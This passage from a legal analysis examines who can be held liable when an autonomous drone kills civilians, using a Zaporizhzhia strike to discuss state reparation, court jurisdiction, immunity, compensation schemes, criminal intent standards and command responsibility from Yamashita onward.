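If Russia had such evidence, Ukraine would have to argue that Russia failed to take precautions. The investigators had found wreckage of the same kind before 6 July, so the design had been flown before, and some of the drones had failed to explode. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the weapon was preprogrammed and had been "trained in virtual reality" to track specific objects. Such training can teach a drone what a propane tank looks like, but it is poor evidence that the drone will clear the roofs of a real city. Russia also had piloted drones and drones that fly to coordinates. It could argue, as Kramer reports, that an autonomous drone can be more accurate than a munition that flies to coordinates. That would be a good answer if the drone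 had hit the wrong part of the station, but it hit a wall on the way there.

The reasoning of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission would help Ukraine, but less than it helped Ethiopia, because one crash is weaker evidence than two stray bomb runs out of three. Ukraine would want to know how many of the drones launched since May had crashed short of their targets, and what the operators changed afterwards. If many had crashed and the flights continued over apartment blocks, Ukraine would have a strong case for a lack of essential care. Russia could not use Eritrea's excuse that it had hardly any experienced crews, because Russia chose to test an experimental weapon when it had others available.

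Russia could not rely on force majeure, because an apartment building on a planned route is not an unforeseen event and the operators could have chosen a different route. It is unknown whether Russia reviewed the drone under Article 36, and it would have no duty to disclose this publicly. The same rules apply to Ukraine, which according to Meduza has been testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, so far with no reported deaths.

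Ukraine has the wreckage and the contents of one minicomputer, while Russia has the orders, the test results and the record of earlier flights. A tribunal could hold Russia's silence about them against it, as the commission did with Eritrea, but only if it had jurisdiction over Russia.

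## How a claim against a state is brought and paid

If a court with jurisdiction over Russia found that Russian forces had launched the Zaporizhzhia drone unlawfully, Article 30 of the ILC Articles would require Russia to stop any continuing breach and, if the circumstances called for it, to give assurances that it would not do the same again. Article 31 would require Russia to make full reparation for the injury, including moral damage such as the families' grief and material damage such as their lost income.

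### What full reparation means

The standard of full reparation goes back to a 1928 judgment about a German-owned factory that Poland had seized at Chorzów. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that reparation must as far as possible wipe out the consequences of the unlawful act. Under Article 34, reparation can take the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction, alone or combined. Restitution (Article 35) means putting things back as they were, which is impossible when people have been killed. Compensation (Article 36) covers any damage that can be valued in money, including proven loss of profits. Satisfaction (Article 37) covers injury that neither restitution nor compensation can make good, and may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology.

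Article 30 could matter more for autonomous weapons than for piloted ones, because a fault in target recognition exists in every drone that runs the same software, while a pilot's mistake is usually his own. The injured state could reasonably ask the army to ground the whole model until engineers had corrected the fault and reviewers had checked the correction. The ICJ may not order this. In *LaGrand* (2001), a case about two Germans whom American officials had not told of their right to consular help, it accepted that a training programme the United States had already begun was a sufficient assurance.

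Several people's errors may combine to cause one death. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 31, the responsible state still answers for all the consequences of its wrongful conduct that are not too remote, unless it can show that a distinct part of the harm came from another cause. Russia could not reduce what it owed for the three deaths by blaming the company that trained the software.

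The amount a state owes for a death is much less settled. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo a single sum of $225 million for harm to people during its occupation of Congolese territory, including an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. The court did not set an amount per death.

The International Law Commission has taken up the subject of compensation. Paparinskis (2024), in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, proposed the topic in a syllabus that starts from the Chorzów judgment, and in 2025 the commission made him its special rapporteur, the member who drafts proposals. According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), he introduced his first report on 7 July 2026 and the members debated it for a week. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, called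 it a solid foundation for the years to come, which suggests that the work will be slow. The members have not yet sent any draft text to their drafting committee. The topic covers only damage from wrongful acts, so it will not help the families of people killed without a breach of international law.

### Who may demand payment

Under Article 42, a state can claim as an injured state if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to it individually, or if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to a group of states or to all states and the breach specially affects the claimant. Ukraine qualifies because the drone killed Ukrainians in a Ukrainian city. Article 48 lets other states, acting in a common interest, demand that the breach stop and that the responsible state make reparation to the injured state or to the victims. In 2022 the ICJ allowed the Gambia to bring a claim of this type against Myanmar under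 the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, although the Gambia had suffered no harm.

Victims are in a weaker position. Article 33 allows that individuals may have their own rights against a state, but does not create any. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I obliges a party that violates the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". It does not specify who receives the compensation, and national courts have mostly held that it is owed to the other state.

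In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in American jets against two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, and the bombs killed many civilians who had gathered around them. Relatives sued Germany, but the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016, holding that international law gave them no direct right to compensation from Germany and that the colonel had not violated his official duties. Germany had already paid many of the families $5,000 each, without accepting any legal obligation.

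Because the claim belongs to the state, the state can decline to bring it, trade it for something else or give it up. In the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, the Allies waived their nationals' claims, and American courts later relied on the waiver to dismiss suits by former prisoners of war. Ukraine could be pressed to give up claims too. Under an American draft peace plan that leaked in November 2025, all parties would have agreed to make no future claims over the war.

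### Finding a court that can hear the case

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. A state can consent for one case, in a treaty that refers disputes to the court, or in a general declaration. Russia has made no general declaration, and neither the Geneva Conventions nor Additional Protocol I refers disputes to the court.

Ukraine has therefore had to look for other treaties with such a clause. In 2022 it relied on the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had invaded on the false pretext that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas. In February 2024 the court held that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not whether the invasion breached the convention, because using force on a false pretext would not in itself violate it. A claim over an attack on a petrol station would have an even weaker link to the convention.

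The European Court of Human Rights used to offer individuals and states another route for claims against Russia. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, so the court, which ruled on Flight 17, has no jurisdiction over a Russian strike in July 2026.

### State immunity

Victims might instead sue in their own country's courts. State immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally may not hear claims against another state, usually prevents this.

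The leading case is *Germany v. Italy*, which the ICJ decided in 2012. German forces had seized Luigi Ferrini in Italy in 1944 and deported him to forced labour in Germany. In 2004 Italy's highest civil court allowed him to sue, reasoning that a state loses its immunity when it commits international crimes. Other Italian victims then sued, and Italian courts also declared enforceable a Greek judgment over the massacre of civilians at Distomo. Germany argued only that Italian courts could not hear the claims, and did not deny that the acts were unlawful.

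The ICJ agreed with Germany by twelve votes to three. Italy argued that Germany had broken rules so fundamental that it could not claim immunity. The court replied that those rules do not conflict with immunity, because immunity determines which courts may hear a case, not whether the conduct was lawful. It also held that Germany was immune even though the acts took place on Italian soil, because customary law still grants immunity for what armed forces do in an armed conflict. Italy's last argument was that the victims had no other remedy. The court expressed surprise and regret that Germany had refused to compensate Italian soldiers whom it had denied the status of prisoners of war, but found no state practice that makes immunity depend on whether victims have another remedy.

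The reasoning is coherent, but it leaves victims without a court in which to enforce their right. Some national courts have refused to accept that result. Italy's Constitutional Court decided in 2014 that applying the judgment would violate the right of access to a court, and in April 2022 Ukraine's Supreme Court held that Russia could not rely on immunity in a suit over a death caused by its aggression. A family from Zaporizhzhia could therefore probably win a judgment in Kyiv. Collecting the money would be harder, because a separate and stricter immunity protects state property abroad that serves government purposes. Naiduk (2026), in *War compensations for Ukrainians*, reported in September that some victims were trying civil actions but no Ukrainian had yet received compensation for the war.

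### Proof when the defendant holds the data

*Corfu Channel*, the case about the mines off Albania, is also the main authority on proving facts that only the other side knows. Britain had no direct evidence that Albania knew of the mines. The ICJ reasoned that a state with exclusive control of its territory often holds the only direct evidence, so the victim may rely more freely on inference, provided it leaves "no room for reasonable doubt". The court inferred Albania's knowledge from the close watch it had kept on the channel and from the findings of naval experts sent to the coast by the court, who concluded that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying mines.

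This reasoning suits autonomous weapons because only the army that launched a drone has its test results, mission file and records of earlier flights. A claimant with several wrecks could show that the same model kept crashing in the same way, and ask the court to infer that the operators knew.

The same judgment is less helpful to claimants when a state refuses to disclose evidence. Britain cited naval secrecy in refusing the court's request for the orders behind its ships' passage through the channel, and the court drew no conclusion against it. In Bosnia's genocide case, decided in 2007, the ICJ also declined to make Serbia produce unedited records of its defence council. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was willing to hold Eritrea's silence about the Mekele pilots against it, but a state that pleads military secrecy over its drone software before the ICJ could cite the court's own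 two decisions in its support.

Winning does not guarantee payment either. In December 1949 the court awarded Britain about £844,000, and Albania refused to pay. The two states did not settle until 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to the return of Albanian gold that the Allies had recovered from Germany and kept in London.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Among incidents that led to a claim between states, the closest parallel to a killing by an autonomous weapon is the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq War. The cruiser had entered Iranian territorial waters while fighting Iranian gunboats. The plane, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on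 board, 66 of them children.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that detects and tracks aircraft, helps the crew identify them and guides missiles to them. Aegis can fire without a person approving each shot, but the ship was not using that mode at the time. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire because he believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards his ship.

The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported a descending aircraft with a military code, which the investigators attributed to stress and an expectation of attack. The display may have contributed, because it showed altitude on a small screen without showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had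 broadcast warnings, but the airliner could not receive those sent on a military frequency, and its pilots may not have recognised that the others were addressed to them.

The United States said it had acted in self-defence. President Reagan expressed regret and promised payments to the families on a humanitarian basis, and in 1989 the State Department offered between $100,000 and $250,000 for each victim. Iran sued at the ICJ in May 1989, relying on two civil aviation treaties that refer disputes to the court. The United States objected that neither treaty gave the court jurisdiction. The court never ruled on the objection or the merits, because the two governments settled in February 1996.

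| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Each Iranian victim who earned a wage | $300,000 |
| Each other Iranian victim | $150,000 |
| Total for the 248 Iranian victims covered | $61.8 million |
| Whole settlement, including unrelated Iranian claims | $131.8 million |

In the agreement, the United States recognised the incident as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret, but it described the payments as *ex gratia*, meaning that it made them without a legal duty. In terms of the ILC Articles, Iran obtained money and an expression of regret, but no admission of a breach and no apology. American courts dismissed the families' suits against the government and the makers of the ship's equipment without ruling on responsibility.

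Seven years of litigation added $50,000 per victim to the 1989 offer. Iraq agreed in 1989 to pay about $27 million, or roughly $740,000 each, for the 37 American sailors whom one of its pilots had killed by mistake on the frigate *Stark* in 1987. The difference probably reflects bargaining power and American earnings more than law. The airliner settlement left open the legal question that matters most for autonomous weapons, which is whether a state is responsible when its forces honestly but wrongly take a civilian aircraft for a military one. Most of what is known about the error comes from recordings that the US Navy chose to examine and publish.

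### Kuwait

The UN used a different method after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss, damage or injury that the invasion and occupation caused to foreign governments, nationals and corporations. It then set up the UN Compensation Commission to value the losses and pay for them from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, at first 30 per cent.

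The commission received about 2.7 million claims worth $352 billion and awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. Iraq made the final payment in January 2022. The commission dealt with individuals before companies and governments, and it sampled and grouped claims because it could not try each one. A close relative of someone who died could receive a fixed $2,500, up to $10,000 per family, with simple proof of the death and the relationship. Relatives with evidence of larger losses could claim more. The fixed payments were a small fraction of what the families of the Flight 655 victims received, though those families had to wait for two governments to agree.

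For claims about weapons, the most important feature was that claimants did not have to prove that anyone had broken IHL. The wrongful act was the invasion itself, so the commission treated losses from military operations by either side as Iraq's responsibility. A family whose house an American bomb had hit by accident could therefore claim against Iraq. If the law treats every death in an unlawful war as a consequence of the war, it does not matter whether the software, the operator or nobody was at fault.

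The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that Eritrea had started its war with Ethiopia unlawfully, but declined to hold it liable for all the damage that followed. In its final awards, the Commission gave Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea and its nationals about $164 million. Neither state is known to have paid.

### Ukraine

Russia can veto any Security Council resolution modelled on the one about Kuwait, so Ukraine and its supporters have gone through the UN General Assembly and the Council of Europe. Under their plan, a register collects claims and evidence, a commission will decide the amounts, and a fund may one day pay them.

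The register has been open since April 2024. *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (Council of Europe, 2026) reports 195,000 claims at the end of September, of which staff had accepted and recorded about 65,000. *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) puts the number at 210,000 in late November.

The commission does not exist yet. Its founding treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), needs 25 ratifications from signatories that together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. According to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026), 40 countries and the EU had signed by 1 October, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified. About ten more had told Ukraine they would soon, which would still leave the total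 around five short. The German parliament approved the convention in October, and Germany's ratification would be especially valuable because its share of the budget counts towards the required half. The convention takes effect at least three months after the last required ratification, so if that came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Under the text of the convention, the commission could take a claim over the Zaporizhzhia strike. Article 3 covers damage that Russia's wrongful acts have caused to people on Ukrainian territory since 24 February 2022. Those acts expressly include the aggression itself and violations of IHL, and the commission must treat Russia as responsible for all the damage they caused. The Register of Damage for Ukraine's *Submit a claim* lists the death of an immediate family member and serious personal injury among the categories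 already open, so the families of Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii need not wait for the commission before filing.

If the commission follows the Kuwait approach, the families will have to prove the death, the relationship and the cause, but not that the drone was autonomous or that the petrol station was a civilian object. The convention leaves the standards of evidence and compensation to the commission's governing council, which has yet to write them and might require a closer link between the invasion and each loss. The council's rules will also have to cover harder cases, such as a Ukrainian interceptor drone that selects its own target and falls on a Ukrainian house.

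Payment is the weakest part of the plan. Under Article 21 the members expect Russia to fund the awards but do not have to contribute, and claimants cannot enforce an award in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. Russia can join only by accepting responsibility for the war and agreeing to honour the awards. Financial institutions in the EU held roughly €210 billion of frozen Russian central-bank money at the end of 2025, but European leaders decided that December to raise a loan for Ukraine by borrowing jointly rather than against those assets. Immunity also protects central-bank reserves more strongly than most state property, so a Ukrainian family with a final award could not simply ask a Belgian court to seize them.

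## Criminal liability of the people who launch or build the weapon

In a criminal case over an autonomous weapon, the prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed an act the law defines as a crime, with the mental element that crime requires. The mental element causes most of the difficulty, because someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will attack.

### Attacking civilians and launching a disproportionate attack

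Two treaties define the most relevant crimes. Additional Protocol I lists "grave breaches" that states must prosecute in their own courts. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the crimes the ICC can try.

Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects or against civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities. Bo and colleagues point out that the statute punishes directing the attack, whereas Additional Protocol I also requires that the attack kill or injure civilians. An ICC prosecutor could therefore charge someone who intentionally directed a drone at civilians, even if it missed.

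Article 8 also covers disproportionate attacks, in which the attacker knows that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage he anticipates. The protocol's version omits the word "clearly". The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which its member states adopted to help judges apply the statute, appears to require that the attacker himself judged the harm to be excessive. A commander who foresaw many deaths but honestly thought the target justified them may therefore have a defence.

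Neither treaty makes failing to take precautions a crime in itself, but such a failure can help prove that a commander meant to hit civilians.

### Intent at the ICC and recklessness in *Galić*

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Lubanga* (2014), the ICC's Appeals Chamber read those words to require virtual certainty. Someone who thinks civilian deaths are possible, or even likely, does not intend them in this sense. Massingham and McKenzie conclude that it will be very difficult to prosecute anyone for an autonomous weapon that has "gone rogue", because its operator may not have been virtually certain of what it would do.

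The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied a lower standard. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. In 2003 the tribunal held that the protocol's requirement that an attacker act "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. The prosecutor also had to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. For a disproportionate attack, the attacker had to know of circumstances that would have led a reasonably well-informed person to expect excessive casualties. The Appeals Chamber upheld the reading of "wilfully" in 2006 and raised Galić's sentence from 20 years to life.

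The ICC seems unlikely to convict for recklessness, although some lawyers think it could adopt the lower standard too. They point out that Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and argue that "intentionally" in Article 8 should mean the same as "wilfully" in the protocol from which the crime derives. But the drafters chose a different word, and Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. In 2008 an ICC pre-trial chamber in the case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga required direct intent for attacks on civilians.

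### The four kinds of wrongful killing

| | ICC, under Article 30 | ICTY, under *Galić* |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Guilty | Guilty |
| Reckless use | Usually not guilty | Guilty |
| Careless use | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Unforeseeable error | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A careless commander can still face punishment under national law. Some states treat negligent killing in war as a crime and others as a disciplinary offence, according to Bo and colleagues. Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that nobody can or should be criminally liable for unforeseeable errors, since no human acted intentionally or recklessly. This seems right, because prison is a poor response to errors nobody could have foreseen.

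The two standards differ mainly over recklessness. In the earlier example, a drone attacks a household water tank instead of a fuel tank one time in fifty. If a commander launches 200 of these drones and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, which is close to virtual certainty. If that were enough for criminal liability, any commander could become a war criminal by launching enough drones, and so could any artillery officer by firing enough shells, since some always stray.

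The crime of attacking civilians requires that civilians be the object of the attack, so a commander who sends drones after fuel tanks does not commit it merely because he expects some households to be hit. He must instead weigh the expected civilian deaths when he judges proportionality. A very high error rate would change this, because the judges in *Galić* accepted that an indiscriminate attack may amount to a direct attack on civilians, but no court has set the rate at which that happens.

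### Whether accepting a known risk is enough

Marta Bo, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has made the fullest case for punishing risk-taking. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), she considered weapons that carry out only part of the targeting, with people doing the rest. She argued that courts should accept recklessness or *dolus eventualis* as a sufficient mental state. *Dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law, applies when a person foresees a harmful result as likely and accepts it. Bo reasoned that someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians acts criminally, even if hitting them is only one possible outcome.

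Bo nevertheless concluded that most prosecutions would fail even under this lower standard, because a user who does not see a risk cannot have accepted it. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and the design of those systems often hides their weaknesses.

This conclusion depends on how specific the user's awareness must be. A sensible rule would require the user to be aware of a particular weakness in conditions like those of the launch, which is more than knowing that software fails but less than knowing the exact failure. Under that rule, a commander who has read that his drone confuses water tanks with fuel tanks is reckless if he sends it over rooftops full of water tanks without a good military reason, even though he cannot tell which tank it will hit.

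Such a rule gives commanders a reason not to read the test results. *I Plead Ignorance* (Kwik 2026) models how a user's mental state changes after an autonomous weapon has killed civilians once and he must decide whether to investigate. If he investigates and finds the fault, any later launch may be reckless, but if he does not investigate, he can still plead ignorance. Criminal law therefore rewards him for neglecting his duty under the law of war to monitor his weapons. States have the opposite incentive. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, for example, counted Eritrea's failure to investigate the Mekele bombing against it. A court applying *Galić* could reduce the problem by treating an unexplained earlier killing as notice of a serious risk. The ICC could not easily do so, because suspicion falls short of the virtual certainty it requires.

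A different problem arises when someone could have stopped the weapon. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which a weapon programmed to attack a tank instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and the weapon's operator fails to intervene. It is unclear whether this failure counts as directing an attack at civilians. The states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so they left it out.

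### Heller and Bo on mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who has advised the ICC prosecutor on war crimes, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics make too much of the accountability gap. He thinks it matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists when armies use human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he honestly but mistakenly believes is an enemy tank commits no war crime. Neither does a soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions, as long as he did not suspect that it might. Heller expects autonomous weapons to misidentify targets less often than soldiers do, and so to leave fewer such killings unpunished.

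Bo replied in May 2025 in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She agreed that the gap already exists, and thought it wider than Heller described, but denied that it is inevitable. In her view, it persists partly because the law concentrates on intended harm and governments have little will to pursue unintended harm. She also doubted that human and machine errors can be compared. Armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors, and people and software work together, so a single error may have causes in both. She warned that courts may blame the wrong person. In some aviation cases, pilots still took the blame for accidents after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

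Heller (2025) defended the comparison in a rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, citing psychological research on how people err under stress and data on how accurately soldiers shoot. He added that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state must show that it does. He did not respond to Bo's proposals on criminal law.

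Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the number of unpunished killings or the share of mistaken killings that go unpunished. If soldiers kill civilians by mistake in 100 attacks and prosecutors can prove recklessness in ten, 90 attacks go unpunished. If drones doing the same work make 50 such mistakes and prosecutors can prove recklessness in only one, 49 go unpunished, which is the improvement Heller has in mind. But the share that goes unpunished rises from 90 to 98 per cent, so the people who launch drones have less reason to fear a trial and less reason to avoid mistakes. The improvement could also disappear if cheap drones led armies to attack more often.

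Heller shows that killings for which no one is guilty are nothing new, so they alone are not a good reason to ban autonomous weapons. His prediction that the gap will shrink depends on evidence about accuracy that nobody yet has. Bo shows that the size of the gap depends partly on legal choices that states could change. She also expects courts to move from direct intent towards standards based on knowledge and risk, but when she wrote, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an AI-enabled weapon. Her 2021 article suggests that such a change would lead to few convictions.

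### Developers

Engineers decide much of what an autonomous weapon will attack, but seldom where or when an army uses it. A prosecutor would most likely charge a developer with aiding someone else's crime, unless the developer deliberately designed the weapon to kill civilians.

Timing is one obstacle to holding developers liable for war crimes, as Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack explained in a 2014 article that Bo and colleagues draw on. A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but developers usually finish their work before the conflict begins. This obstacle does not apply to engineers who write or update software during a war.

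The developer must also know that his work will assist a crime. That is hard to prove when the work is divided among many teams, and someone who labelled images of fuel tanks may not know which army uses the images. The Rome Statute also requires him to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers disagree about what this adds, but an engineer who foresees misuse and keeps working for his salary probably does not meet the test. The ICTY required only knowledge and a substantial effect on the crime.

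A 1946 case suggests which people in a company are most at risk of conviction. A British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. It sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death for supplying the gas knowing that the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after the court's legal adviser questioned whether he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. By that reasoning, a manager who keeps selling a drone after reports of attacks on homes is at greater risk of conviction than the programmer. The ICC cannot try the company itself because it tries only natural persons.

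### The people behind the Zaporizhzhia drone

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He asks who intended the three deaths of 6 July, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He also argues that prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

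He is probably right that no court could convict the operators of directing an attack at the people sheltering beside the building. But the operators chose a particular petrol station as well as a category of target. If whoever planned the attack knew the station was an ordinary civilian one, he intended to attack a civilian object. He can commit that crime without choosing a victim and without anyone dying. Neither the software's choice among the tanks nor the crash would help him.

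ICC judges have already applied this crime to two Russian officers, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, in arrest warrants issued in March 2024 over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The judges added that, even if some of the installations were military objectives, the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive. A prosecutor could charge the attack on the petrol station in the same two ways.

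The soldiers who launched the drone may be less guilty than the planner. If the planner told them the station was a military fuel depot, they did not know they were attacking a civilian object. If they did know, an order would be a weak excuse, because Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows that defence only if, among other conditions, the order was not manifestly unlawful.

If the station did supply Ukrainian forces, the case would be much harder. The planner would be guilty of launching a disproportionate attack only if he knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and a planner who expected the drone to clear the apartment building did not expect it to kill anyone there. Earlier flights would then be crucial evidence. At the ICC, they would help the prosecution only if the drones had crashed so regularly that he was virtually certain another would crash among civilians. Under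 *Galić*, it might be enough that he knew the drones kept falling short over housing and sent another one anyway.

A trial would most likely take place in a Ukrainian court, and Ukrainian law is closer to *Galić*. Under Ukraine's Criminal Code, a person acts with indirect intent if he foresees a harmful result and consciously allows it without wishing for it. But prosecutors would need Russia's flight record, and a criminal court, unlike the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, may not treat a defendant's silence as evidence against him.

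Those who trained the software could not use the timing of their work as a defence, because Russia was already at war when it began testing these drones over the city. The Ukrainian investigators say the developers trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, which many petrol stations have. This is some evidence that the developers knew how the army would use the drone, though armies also store fuel in tanks. At the ICC, a prosecutor would also have to prove that they meant to help the army attack civilian objects.

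## How command responsibility works, from Yamashita to the International Criminal Court

An officer can also be criminally liable for a war crime he neither ordered nor wanted. Under command responsibility, a superior is guilty if his subordinates committed crimes, he knew or had good enough reason to know about them, and he did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) points out that prosecutors have often relied on this doctrine when they could not prove a leader's direct involvement.

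Most of the argument since 1945 has been about the knowledge required to convict a commander. Kwik's model suggests that, under the ordinary rules on intent, a soldier may be less likely to be convicted if he does not investigate an unexplained killing. Command responsibility could stop his superiors from avoiding conviction in the same way, but only if a commander who never asked what his troops were doing can be guilty. Tribunals have disagreed about whether he can.

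### Before 1945

Command responsibility is much older than the modern tribunals. *Command Responsibility for War Crimes* (Parks, 1973) describes a trial in 1474 at which 28 judges from the Holy Roman Empire condemned Peter von Hagenbach for crimes he had a duty as a knight to prevent. Under articles of war that Massachusetts adopted in April 1775, an officer who ignored complaints about his soldiers could be punished as if he had committed the offences himself. In 1901 an American military court in the Philippines sentenced Pedro Cruz, a guerrilla leader, to death for permitting the murder of two American prisoners.

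Cruz permitted a particular crime, and the Massachusetts rule applied to officers who had received a complaint. General Yamashita's case is harder because his army killed thousands of civilians and he said he had known nothing about it.

### The trial of General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's 14th Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed on Leyte. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered, raped and starved civilians and prisoners across the islands. Yamashita surrendered in September 1945, and a commission of five American officers tried him in Manila that autumn. The main published record of the trial is *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), compiled by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, an Allied body that collected reports of such trials.

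The charge accused Yamashita of having "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty" to control his troops, permitting their atrocities. It did not accuse him of killing anyone or ordering a killing. The prosecutors supported the charge with 123 allegations, one of which covered the killing or mistreatment of more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province. They filed 59 of them on the day the hearings began.

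Yamashita's lawyers hardly disputed the atrocities. They argued that he could not have known of them or stopped them. He had arrived with few experienced officers and little food or fuel, and American attacks gradually cut his links with his units until, he testified, he was "completely out of touch with the situation". Naval troops committed the worst killings in Manila. They had come under his command only about a month earlier, and he was 150 miles away. He could order them to advance or retreat but could not discipline them or replace their officers. He had also ordered the army to leave the city.

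According to *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, the prosecution answered that Yamashita had received reports about guerrillas in Batangas, that many atrocities happened close to his headquarters, and that a general who cannot control his troops should tell his superiors so they can replace him. The prosecutor called the case one of criminal negligence and compared Yamashita to a person who operates something dangerous without due care.

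In its judgment of 7 December 1945, the commission held that a commander may be criminally liable if serious crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt "to discover and control" them. It rejected as "absurd" the idea of treating a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. The commission found that Japanese officers had supervised many of the atrocities and that Yamashita had failed to provide the control the circumstances required. It sentenced him to death without finding that he knew of any of the crimes.

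### The Supreme Court and its two dissenters

Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled against him on 4 February 1946 by six votes to two. Chief Justice Harlan Stone held that the law of war requires a commander to take the appropriate measures within his power to stop his troops from committing crimes. If he fails to take them and crimes follow, he can be personally liable. Stone inferred this duty from several treaties, including the Hague rules of 1907, under which lawful forces must have a commander "responsible for his subordinates". The majority did not review the evidence, because it considered the adequacy of Yamashita's measures a question for the officers who had tried him.

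Justice Frank Murphy thought the charge had no basis in international law. American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and his control of his army, and then condemned him for lacking control. Murphy argued that a victor cannot fairly judge how well a defeated general managed under such an attack. He read the Hague phrase as probably meaning only that a commander answers to some higher authority. He accepted that commanders can sometimes be liable for failing to act, and that proof of knowledge would have made the problem "entirely different".

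Justice Wiley Rutledge objected mainly to the procedure, because the commission had accepted hearsay and untested affidavits and the defence had had almost no time to prepare. He also could not tell from the judgment whether Yamashita had knowingly let his troops commit crimes or had negligently failed to find out about them. In a capital case, he argued, the charge and the findings should have made that clear. The US Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

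### Whether the commission convicted him without knowledge

The prosecutors had offered direct evidence that Yamashita knew. Two Filipinos who had worked with the Japanese testified that he had ordered mass killings. One of them named a general's grandson as the interpreter at a conversation about the order, but the grandson denied that the conversation had taken place. Yamashita's chief legal officer testified that he had told Yamashita there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas. Yamashita nodded, according to this witness, and about 600 people were then put to death after only an investigation by two officers. Yamashita denied receiving any such report. The commission did not say which of these witnesses it believed.

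The United Nations War Crimes Commission's commentary concludes that the crimes were so widespread that Yamashita "either knew or had the means of knowing" about them. It adds that some courts may have treated the means of knowledge as equivalent to knowledge. In their plea for clemency, five of his lawyers argued that the findings showed, at worst, ordinary negligence.

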